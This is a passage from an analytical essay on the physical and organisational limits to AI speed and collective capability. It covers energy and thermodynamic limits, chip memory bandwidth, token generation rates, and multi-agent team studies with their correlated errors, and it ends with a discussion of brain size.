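On these figures, a thousandfold speed-up would be expensive but not impossible. Ten kilowatts is about what 14 H100s draw, and engineers already know how to cool chips that give off this much heat per square meter. The machine would cost $8,800 a year to run, but it would do a thousand years of thinking in that time, so each year of thought would still cost about $9. A data center can increase its power use a thousandfold, unlike an animal that has to find its own food.

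A millionfold speed-up looks much harder. A data center could supply 10 megawatts, but no known material could survive that much heat in something the size of a brain. Engineers would have to spread the machine out, which would lengthen its wires and slow it down.

These estimates assume a machine as efficient as a brain, with memory and computing in the same place, and nobody has built one. On an ordinary AI chip, the numbers that describe the connections are stored in separate memory about 3 centimeters away. Cannell calculates that fetching all of them for a brain-sized model would take about 3 kilojoules per step, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second. At a thousand times that speed, a single mind would need 300 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. His figures for the same speed-up therefore range from 10 kilowatts to 300 megawatts, depending on how the machine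 is built.

The energy spent on moving data also forces a choice between speed and memory. If a mind uses all of its memory at every step, then

data moved per second = size of memory × steps per second

With a fixed supply of energy, a mind that runs a thousand times faster can use only a thousandth as much memory. Cannell thinks a large, slow memory is the better choice, because anything that learns has to store at least what it has observed. That would explain why evolution produced slow brains. But the tradeoff doesn't prevent people with more than the brain's 10 watts to spend from building a mind with both a large memory and a high speed.

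Cannell concludes that a superintelligence on conventional hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware with the same clock rate. That artificial brain might be far faster than a human one, so his conclusion does not rule out digital minds that outpace people.

### How much energy a computation must use

Cannell's power figures depend on his claim that nobody can greatly reduce the energy per operation. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the brain was about six orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. If he was right, a machine close to the limit could think a thousand times faster than a brain on about a hundredth of a watt.

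The limit in question is Landauer's, which sets the minimum heat from erasing one bit. At a room temperature T of about 300 kelvin, with k standing for Boltzmann's constant, it is

E = kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 0.018 electronvolts

An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy because the bit ends up as 0 whether it started as 0 or 1, which leaves the computer with fewer possible states. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states of the computer and its surroundings cannot shrink, so the surroundings must gain states, which they do by warming up. When a computer adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the sum, 16 bits go in and about 8 come out, so it must use at least the energy needed to erase about 8 bits.

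Cannell argues that any practical computer has to use far more energy than this. A bit held with only 0.02 electronvolts would flip by accident 49% of the time, so he allows about 1 electronvolt for a reliable one. He also thinks the brain's synapses do something like multiplication with continuously varying signals, which takes thousands of charged particles to do precisely. Wires use energy too, and he models each one as a row of tiles about a nanometer long, counting the energy needed to pass a bit from each tile to the next.

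The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that physics doesn't require computation to use this much energy. A computer may need 1 electronvolt to hold a bit reliably, but it could in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's estimate for an 8-bit multiplication at about 6,000 electronvolts and the minimum for a digital version at under 0.32. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and superconducting wires, which already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, lose almost none.

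Cannell replied in the comments that he meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat. Reversible computers recover that energy, but he said almost nobody was working on them. He acknowledged that he sometimes forgot to add this qualification. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he says he is arguing against a particular scenario in which an AI becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours. An AI could not count on inventing a new kind of computer in that time. But another commenter pointed out that it might not need one, because someone could make more chips.

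A 2023 prize contest for technical arguments about Cannell's claims drew more than 100 comments. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Erdil, DaemonicSigil, Steven Byrnes and a commenter called spxtr won $150 each, some of it from Cannell.

The clearest argument was a worked example of a coaxial cable. Cannell had put the minimum energy needed to send a bit along a wire at about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) per millimeter. A commercial cable 100 meters long loses about nine tenths of a 5-gigahertz signal as heat, but the signal can carry so many bits that the loss is only about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, less than 1/150 of Cannell's minimum. The problem with the tiles, Byrnes explained, might be that a voltage rise at one end of a very short wire reaches the whole wire at practically the same time, so no chain of separate bits passes the message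 along.

The organizer, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, came out of the contest "much more skeptical" and called the tile model likely invalid. However, the organizer judged the entries as a layman and rewarded new technical arguments, so the result was not a verdict from physicists. The cable is also weaker evidence about chips than about the supposed law, because it is far too thick to put on a chip. Wires on chips do use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, for practical reasons. Cannell may therefore be roughly right about today's computers, though he was probably wrong about why. Even his own figures allow a thousandfold speed-up, and if his critics are right about future computers, fast minds would need less power than he thought.

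### Will moving data stop the progress of chips?

Tim Dettmers, who is known for methods of running large AI models on modest hardware, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that the difficulty of moving data has almost ended the improvement of AI chips. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the numbers still have to travel from memory, and he says the resources needed to move them rise with the square of the distance. For example, the small memories inside a processor all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their contents are farther away. Dettmers says a designer could easily fit enormous arithmetic power onto a chip and then have no way to supply it with data.

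He thinks chips stopped offering much more performance for the money around 2018. The gains since then came from changes designers can make only once, such as storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, then 8, then 4. He expected improvements in how companies connect chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. Since he also believes steady progress requires exponentially growing resources, he expected scaling to continue for one or two more years.

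Dan Fu, who leads the team at Together AI that writes low-level software for chips, published a reply the same month. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his case that the industry wastes most of its hardware's capacity. Large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and models answering users often use less than 10%. Perfect software could therefore speed up training about fivefold on the same chips and increase the output of answers more than tenfold. Fu also pointed out that the models of 2025 had trained on older chips, so they did not yet reflect what the newest chips could do. The two men later debated their essays on a podcast, FirstMark's *The End of GPU Scaling?*.

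Fu gives good reason to think the physical limits are further off than Dettmers suggests, though he doesn't deny that they exist. The test scores Todd collected show that AI models kept improving quickly in the year after Dettmers wrote. This is evidence against an early plateau in what models can do, but it doesn't settle whether chips have stopped improving.

Neither argument directly addresses serial speed. Dettmers mostly discusses how much computing people can afford. The unused capacity Fu describes exists largely because processors have to wait for data. A company can use that time to process other users' work, which increases how much it can run in parallel but doesn't make any single instance think faster.

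### How fast language models write

A language model processes all the tokens of its input in parallel and then generates its output one token at a time, as Epoch AI explains. It can read in parallel because the whole text already exists. It has to write in sequence because each token depends on all the earlier ones, so it can't choose the word that follows "Paris" until it has chosen "Paris". That is why a model can take in a book in seconds and still need several minutes to write a long report.

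For every token it writes, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. Llama-3 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight H100s can together read about 27,000 gigabytes a second, and each token takes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations:

time to read the weights = 405 / 27,000 ≈ 15 milliseconds

time to do the arithmetic = 8 × 10¹¹ / (8 × 10¹⁵) = 0.1 milliseconds

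Reading the weights limits the model to about 66 tokens a second, however fast the chips can multiply. When the model serves one user, the chips' arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

The company can use that idle time to serve more people. Once the chips have fetched a weight, they can apply it to a hundred conversations almost as easily as to one. The arithmetic for a hundred tokens takes 10 milliseconds, which is still less than the 15 milliseconds spent reading the weights. Each user waits about as long as before, and the hardware produces a hundred times as much text. Web Directions' *Reiner Pope*, a summary of a lecture by the chip designer of that name, describes how the cost per token falls as more conversations are processed together, until arithmetic becomes the limit. In this example, that would happen at about 150 conversations. In practice the gain is smaller,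 because the chips must also read a separate record of each conversation.

To make one instance faster, the company could divide the weights among more chips, so that each has less to read. But the chips would then spend more of their time exchanging results, and fewer users would share the cost. Developers do sell some extra speed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode that is roughly 2.5 times as fast, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

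The leading models of September 2026 wrote at similar speeds. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model at 62.2 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting at 54 tokens a second, and at 71 a few days later, so small differences between models mean little.

A rate of 62.2 tokens a second is about 47 words a second, at three quarters of a word per token. How impressive that is depends on the human activity we compare it with.

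| Human activity | Words per second | How many times faster the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reading, at 240 words a minute | 4 | 12 |
| Speaking, at 150 words a minute | 2.5 | 19 |
| Fast typing, at 60 words a minute | 1 | 47 |
| Finished prose, at 1,000 words in an eight-hour day | 0.035 | 1,300 |

Typing is probably the most natural comparison, but it has several weaknesses. Models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. If a model wrote nine tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, the answer would arrive at under 5 words a second, about twice the speed of speech. People also think without writing anything down, and nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a minute of silent thought. Technical text and code often take more tokens per word. In a comment under his essay, Erdil counted 50 tokens as only 20 words, which would reduce the factor of 47 to about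 25.

Models also differ in how much they write to solve the same problems. Fable 5.1 produced 110 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' tests, while GPT-6 Astra produced between 54 million and 60 million. The two write at about the same rate, so Astra would finish in roughly half the time. A developer could therefore make a model solve problems twice as fast by training it to reason more briefly, even if it wrote no more tokens per second.

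MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists Inception's Mercury 2 at 1,075 tokens a second. That is about 17 times as fast as Fable 5.1. Mercury 2 drafts many tokens at once and then refines them, which partly avoids the need to write in order, but it is a much less capable model than Fable 5.1. Erdil describes this as a general trade-off between quality and speed, since a model with fewer layers has fewer steps to complete.

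He also notes that computers' speed advantage shrinks greatly as tasks become broader. A computer multiplies large numbers more than ten billion times faster than a person, but it writes text only tens of times faster. If the pattern continues, the first AI that can do everything a person can might not be much faster than a person. But human-level AI could also start slow and become very fast some years later, as chess computers did. In 1997 an ordinary computer needed far more thinking time than the best humans to play as well as they did, while a phone can now beat any of them with only seconds to think.

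Leading models are still a long way from the factor of 10,000. Erdil estimated that they wrote about 50 tokens a second in early 2024, and the leading models of September 2026 were barely faster, although far more capable. Developers seem to have used better hardware to run larger models and serve more users rather than to increase speed. Erdil's figures also imply a top speed for a chip like the A100. If all 200 multiplications took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, each token would take 0.9 milliseconds. The model would then write about 1,100 tokens, or 830 words, a second, which is 830 times as fast as a quick typist. Reaching a factor of 10,000 would take a chip with much shorter delays or a model with far fewer steps in a row.

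### Half a million lines in eleven days

How quickly AI finishes a large job can give a misleading impression of how fast it thinks. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated the tool's code, about 535,000 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days.

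A programmer working alone who translated and tested 500 lines a day would need 1,070 working days, or a little over four years, to finish the job. Claude finished it about 140 times as fast. Working day and night explains a factor of about four. The remaining factor of about 30 could come from one instance working 30 times as fast as a programmer, from 30 instances working at a programmer's speed, or from some combination of the two. About 130 programmers thinking at normal speed could in principle have finished just as soon.

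At about 10 tokens a line, the finished program comes to some 5 million tokens, which one instance could write in a day at Fable 5.1's speed. But the work also includes reading the old code, reasoning about it, running tests and discarding failed attempts. If Claude wrote 50 tokens for every one it kept, a single instance would need about 50 days, so at least five would have to work at once to finish in 11 days.

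Translating a program also suits parallel work unusually well, because different instances can take different files and check each part against the original without waiting for the whole. In a January 2026 essay on using AI agents for his own work, Dettmers similarly finds that programmers usually have many independent jobs, such as fixing bugs, adding features and reviewing code, and can give each one to a separate agent. He thinks most other kinds of work don't divide like this. A long proof in which every step depends on the last would be a better test of serial speed, because adding instances could not shorten the sequence of steps.

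## Do more copies make a more capable whole?

Someone who can run a thousand copies of an AI could give them separate jobs, have them share one large job to finish it sooner, or have them all work on a problem too hard for any one of them. Separate jobs are the easy case, since each copy can, for example, translate a different contract. The time saved on a shared job depends on how much of the work the copies can do in parallel, as Amdahl's law describes. It is much less clear whether many copies can solve a problem that none of them could solve alone.

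Even copies that never communicate can sometimes solve a problem that one copy usually fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one of k copies succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a hundred copies have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and five hundred have a 99% chance. But somebody has to recognize the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones, and if each copy's chance is zero, adding more won't help. The attempts also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve with identical copies.

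### A ceiling on useful researchers

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many chairs, because it can do the same thing twice. Doubling the resources for research doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because two teams that write the same paper add only one paper to human knowledge. The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI makes this point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), and objects that standard models of economic growth ignore this limit. They assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. If that proportion were 40%, going from one researcher to a billion (about 30 doublings) would make progress about 24,000 times faster.

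Trammell thinks this can't be right. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He proposes a different rule:

useful research effort = the smaller of (a) the research effort available and (b) the amount that current tools can put to use at once

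He calls the tools in (b) "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once, and so would software that lets AI agents work in teams. If the available tools let only a million AI researchers work usefully at the same time, a company that could run 320 million would make no faster progress than one that ran a million.

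The ceiling can rise as the tools improve, so what happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast it rises.

| How fast the ceiling rises | What happens to technology |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | It takes off as the standard models predict |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | It still takes off, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may grow faster than before, but the growth rate does not keep rising |

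Trammell argues that AI research faces the ceiling too, because no company could have enough chips to try every experiment at once. A model with 10 trillion weights, even if each could only be 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. A machine that merely stored them all would be so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

Two things limit more realistic research. Experiments have serial depth, meaning some steps must happen in order, so more chips allow more training runs at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also have to coordinate. A million of them are only useful if they can come up with different plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

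Serial depth matters most for the idea that AI could improve itself at an ever-increasing rate. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) finds that growth toward infinity in a finite time is impossible unless the time between one improved AI and the next shrinks rapidly toward zero. Extra copies can make each round of improvement more productive, but they can't shorten a training run.

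Nobody knows how high the ceiling is now. Trammell believes that a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from past growth, because research seldom reached it. He says that nobody can forecast an intelligence explosion without estimating the ceiling, but he doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay one.

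### Naam's case that agents mostly buy speed

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, thinks the evidence already points to severe limits. He agrees that many agents working in parallel can solve many problems faster, but argues that adding agents helps much less with solving harder problems, and that the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He thinks agents can search through possible designs for an AI, but look far less useful for the conceptual breakthroughs that self-improvement would probably need.

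Naam plots the measured gains from adding agents on hard problems next to the gains assumed in forecasts of an intelligence explosion. He scales each curve so that the gain from one agent to ten counts as one unit. This makes the shapes of the curves easier to compare but hides how large the first gain was. At a hundred agents, the measured curves are already far below the assumed ones, and when he extends them to a billion agents, they differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody has run anything like a billion agents, so the far end of every curve is a guess. Naam says there is less data than he would like and that new evidence could change his mind.

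Noah Smith, an economics writer who published Naam's essay, isn't sure how much the argument matters, since the models in these swarms are improving quickly anyway.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a possible reason for the shrinking gains. One agent may do as much as one human engineer on a problem, but two agents don't do as much as two engineers, because the first has already made the improvements that such agents can make. On a loose reading of the evidence, the essay estimates that agents in March 2026 could advance the best known solution to an optimization problem by about a month of professional work. After that, they needed a better model, or better software around it, to go further.

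### Dividing a fixed budget

The largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and MIT. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total computing power. An agent worked alone, as one of several isolated agents, under a coordinator, as one of a group of peers, or in a mixture of the last two.

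| Task | Best or typical team result, compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.8% better with a coordinator |
| Web browsing | 9.2% better with a group of peers |
| Planning in a game | 39% to 70% worse with every kind of team |

These are relative changes, so a rise of 80.8% would take a score of 30% to about 54%. Financial analysis splits into pieces that agents can handle separately. In the planning game, each move limits the later ones, so a team has to divide a single line of reasoning among agents, who leave out some of the information when they message each other.

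Kim and colleagues also found that once a single agent got more than about 45% of a task right, adding others tended to make the results worse. This threshold is rough, because their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results. The model was better at predicting which structure would work best, and was right for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. By their measure, isolated agents amplified errors 17.2 times, but a coordinator that checked the work cut this to 4.4 times.

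A Stanford study had a similar result. According to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, a single agent with the same computing power almost always did at least as well as any of five kinds of team. The teams did better when the researchers corrupted the input text, because a single agent can lose track of what matters in a long, messy document.

Both studies held the total budget fixed, so each agent in a team had less computing power than an agent working alone. That is the right test for a company deciding how to spend its money. But people who expect a great deal from copies usually assume that hardware will be plentiful and that every copy can think as long as it needs. If a team of well-supplied agents does worse than one of its members would alone, its owner can go back to using one.

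Teams of agents seem to do better when they can use more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites a test in which a team of Claude agents beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research tasks. But Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that agents use about 15 times as many tokens, so the team probably cost far more to run.

*AgentFugue* (2026) shows more clearly what each extra copy adds. It tested teams of one, two, three, five and eight copies of a small Qwen model on 100 difficult web-search questions and let the copies share their findings. The average copy became much more accurate as the team grew, but stopped improving at about five copies. Each copy also needed fewer searches, because it could use what the others had found. The team's combined answer kept getting more accurate as the team grew, whichever method the researchers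 used to combine the copies' answers.

### Teams that solved harder problems

The best evidence against Naam comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), by Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft and Berkeley. They gave identical agents the same problem and a shared folder, with no manager or assigned roles. Agents wrote down what they had tried, what had failed and their best score. The researchers told each agent to start with a different approach, and to copy another's only after seeing that it was clearly better.

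In one experiment, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 25 unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, working out the rules and the goal for themselves. Every agent was allowed the same number of moves, whether or not it was in a team.

| Number of agents | Games solved by a team | Games solved by the best of the same number working alone | Lone agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
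| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

The averages are low because this model could not solve most of the games in any arrangement. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games even once. But a lone agent failed at one of those four, LP85, in all 64 attempts, while teams of five solved it 65% of the time.

Luck and extra attempts can't explain that result. A lone agent that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. Five independent agents would then solve the game at most 21% of the time. Extra moves don't explain it either, because a single agent with five times as many moves never did better than 10% on any level of LP85. The agents gained by sharing discoveries, which let the whole team start the next level from the point its luckiest member had reached.

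A second task was to pack shapes like Tetris pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Park and colleagues gave 60 lone agents and 20 teams of three agents three hours each, so both groups had 180 agent-hours. The best lone agent scored 0.883. The best team scored 0.945, beating the previous record of 0.894. Each agent in that team contributed part of the solution. One suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most others, but its own program was too slow for this to help much. A second read the description and wrote a much faster version, and a third then counted contact with the walls as well.

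A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents similarly succeeded in shrinking a program that recognizes handwritten digits. After 96 hours, its version was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best lone agent's and 2,461 for the best human-made version. The team was behind for about the first hour, while its members got organized.

Teams lost their advantage when each agent had too few moves. Five agents with a fifth of the usual moves each did worse on LP85 than one agent with the full allowance. Teams also gained little when they couldn't tell whether they were making progress. On a set of command-line tasks without reliable scores for partial solutions, a team of two did no better than the better of two agents working alone.

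So adding agents can sometimes increase ability as well as speed, at least in small teams that can measure their progress. Park and colleagues warn that the returns may diminish beyond five agents. They also mention that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily at these games, which supports Smith's point because a better model did far more than a team of five could.

Much larger groups have also succeeded, but without such careful comparisons. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof that fluid equations can break down, using about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. At 50 tokens a second, one instance would need over 80 years to write that much, so running many agents at once sped up the work. But OpenAI didn't give a single agent the same problem and a comparable amount of time, so nobody knows whether one could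 have solved it with far less text. A group of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity.

The exchange of messages in that swarm is also revealing. The software engineer Fred Brooks warned in 1975 that the number of possible conversations in a team grows much faster than the team:

pairs of members = n(n − 1) / 2

Eighty agents make 3,160 pairs, and 10,000 make about 50 million. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or about one for every 18 pairs, so most of them can't have exchanged private messages with most of the others. Instead, OpenAI encouraged separate groups to try different approaches, then used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on, so the groups did not have to arrange the exchange themselves.

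### Why a hundred Einsteins might not be enough

A group usually does better than its individual members because they make different mistakes. Suppose several judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, three judges are right 78% of the time, because all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in another 44.1%. With 101 judges, the majority is almost never wrong.

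Now suppose the judges sometimes think alike. On a share c of the questions, they all reason in the same way and are right or wrong together, and on the rest they judge independently. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, but

accuracy of the majority = c × 0.7 + (1 − c) × accuracy of an independent majority

| Number of judges | Independent | Think alike on half the questions | Think alike on 80% of questions |
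|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% | 74% |
| 101 | Over 99.99% | 85% | 76% |

Judges who think alike on half the questions can never get above 85%, even if there are a billion of them. Averaging a group's estimates of a number has a similar limit. If any two members' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n members is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.5, a hundred copies are equivalent to 1.98 independent estimators, and a billion copies are equivalent to about 2.

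Different language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. In one large set of results, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer or with the same basic design, and for more accurate models. Copies of one model probably overlap even more. This measure is not the same as r in the formula, so it doesn't give the number of independent judges that a group of copies is worth.

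Identical agents also often make the same choices when no answer is right or wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a group of 30 agents who started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked agents to make something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. They also ran into similar problems, although they could have warned each other.

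Duplicated decisions can do more damage than duplicated names. When Anthropic's agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they all kept requesting a turn, up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Einstein helped found the theory but never accepted Niels Bohr's view that chance was fundamental to it, and the two argued about it for years. A hundred Einsteins could have done a hundred times as many calculations, but they might all have resisted the same idea. Trammell says the similarity of today's AI copies is a severe limitation, and would be even if each copy were as clever as Einstein.

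The harm from shared mistakes depends on the kind of problem. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject a wrong proof no matter how many copies believe it. Because the copies think alike, they would still leave the same approaches untried, but they wouldn't become confident in a false result. In business or politics, where answers are harder to check, a million copies that agree may offer little more evidence than one.

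### How copies could become better colleagues

Several replies to this pessimism rest on real differences between copies and people. A new instance has the original's skills from the start. As Trammell notes, it can also begin with the same context as its colleagues and read all their code and experiment logs. He thinks the switch from human to machine researchers could therefore cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. There would still be a limit on that number, though a much higher one.

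*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, an essay on LessWrong, similarly predicts that every copy will understand whatever another copy writes. One reply points out that people sometimes can't follow code they wrote the night before. Having the same brain doesn't help them once they have lost the context. Copies can avoid this by sharing the full record of their work, but reading the records of a million other copies would take far more time than any copy has.

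Copies also won't leave to start rival companies. Trammell reports that, in some models of economic growth, this would help technological progress tremendously. A company could show every result to every copy without worrying that one would take it to a competitor. Copies at different companies could still duplicate each other's secret work, as human researchers do now.

Developers can deliberately make copies differ. Trammell expects that further training will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. Simpler methods already help. Park and colleagues told each agent to start from a different approach, and OpenAI assigned some groups to prove that fluids always flow smoothly and others to prove that they don't. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that teams of eight agents did better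 with a mix of models than with a single model. But mixing models may help less in future if accurate models keep converging on the same mistakes.

Coordination also seems to improve as models do, though unevenly. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but most clashed and never became part of it. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted by rarely editing each other's files. Only the newer Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got its changes accepted. All the games were bad, whichever model built them and whether or not the agents had a chief executive.

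In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to make a decision, such as whom to hire, using some facts they all shared and some that only one of them had. The shared facts favored the wrong choice, so the agents could find the right one only by pooling their private facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so even the Mythos 5 groups did worse than one fully informed agent, though by much less than the other groups.

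Anthropic also compared 45 coordinating agents with isolated ones in a search for security flaws. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the isolated agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But the team had more places to look, and in the parts of the code that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a developer would benefit from using both. A team of 45 running the weaker Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

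Developers have only begun to train models for teamwork. Epoch AI expects future models to learn when to start new instances and how to divide work among them, instead of relying on roles that a programmer chose in advance. Nobody can yet say how far this would raise the limit on what a group of instances can do, but it makes experiments with today's agents a poor guide to what much better-trained ones could do together.

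### Measuring the ceiling

Most published experiments can't show where Trammell's ceiling is. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that earlier studies of software teams usually examined either how agents communicate or how many there are, not both.

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem and a fixed period to work on it. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. A group's score would be how much it shortened the training time. A good version of the experiment might go like this:

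1. Give 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of one model the same starting code and a week to improve it, with the same number of chips for each copy.
2. Repeat every run several times, since one lucky discovery can change the result.
3. Run equally large groups of isolated copies, to see what communication adds.
4. Let a single copy work for ten weeks, and compare it with ten copies that worked for one.
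5. Repeat everything with better tools for coordination, and again with a mixture of models.

Ten copies may make less than ten times as much progress in a week as one copy, either because improvements get harder to find as the group gets further or because the copies duplicate work or wait for each other. Running one copy for ten weeks helps tell these explanations apart. If ten copies achieve as much in a week as one does in ten weeks, working in parallel didn't slow them down, and any slowdown came from the problem itself. If they achieve much less, they lost progress to duplicated work or waiting.

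Repeating the test with better tools would show how far the ceiling moves, and that would tell us which of Trammell's three cases holds. A single measurement of today's ceiling would not be enough.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, has developed a way to measure how much agents achieve on such problems at different levels of spending. METR warns that the method works best when progress is fairly smooth, and that agents will look worse on a problem other agents have already worked on. The experiment would therefore need a fresh problem, or a version of NanoGPT from before agents started improving it.

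The records people have already set in the NanoGPT competition are an easier source of evidence. In a separate history of the competition, METR found that training had become 31 times faster. Ideas borrowed unchanged from elsewhere accounted for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0, and newly invented ones for 1.6. Borrowed ideas already existed, so a large group of agents could have tested many of them at once. New inventions accounted for one of the first 20 records, but a third of those set since January 2025. If new inventions tend to build on earlier ones, the group would gain most at the start and then have to make each discovery before it could make the next.

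## Does more or different hardware make thinking better?

Minds that were only faster or more numerous than human minds might still get stuck where people do. A quality superintelligence, as Bostrom called it, would get past those points by having better ideas. A digital mind could do this if more memory, more components or a different design gave it thoughts that a very fast human could not have.

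In one sense, a fast human could work out anything a computer can, because a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any program by hand. But Llama-3 405B needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token, which would take a person doing one operation a second about 25,000 years. Someone a million times faster would still need nine days, and wouldn't know at the end why that token was the right one. So the useful question is whether one mind can quickly reach ideas that another would not reach in any realistic amount of time.

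This advantage is the hardest to reason about because we can't quantify its effect. We can say how many times faster a digital mind runs or how many copies of it there are, but nobody can say what a brain with ten times as many neurons would think. Examples don't help much, since we can only give ones that people already understand. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, wonders whether superintelligence would be like superhuman chess, which people can still follow, or would reach levels nobody could understand. Move 37, a famously surprising move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo, might be either kind, or a new style that people could learn by rethinking Go. But following a good move is much easier than finding it, so even if people can understand a machine's ideas, they might never have come up with them on their own.

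### What brain size can explain

Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and only humans do science. MIRI's reply to Chollet describes a chimpanzee as a smaller brain running the previous generation of software. In that description, both brain size and software differ, so we can't tell from comparing humans with chimpanzees how much each one matters.

Sperm whales have brains five times the size of ours but no technology, which suggests that size is not enough. Mortensen and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice as many as a human. The neocortex is the part of the brain most involved in reasoning, so the usual explanation that whales need large brains to run large bodies doesn't fully account for this. But whales'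 lack of technology is weaker evidence about their minds than it first appears, because an animal with no hands that lives in water can't light a fire or build a tool, however well it thinks.

Small brains can also do well. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* notes that a honeybee, whose brain weighs about a milligram, navigates mazes and landscapes about as well as a mammal. An elephant's brain is five million times larger, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it. A computer would largely avoid this delay.

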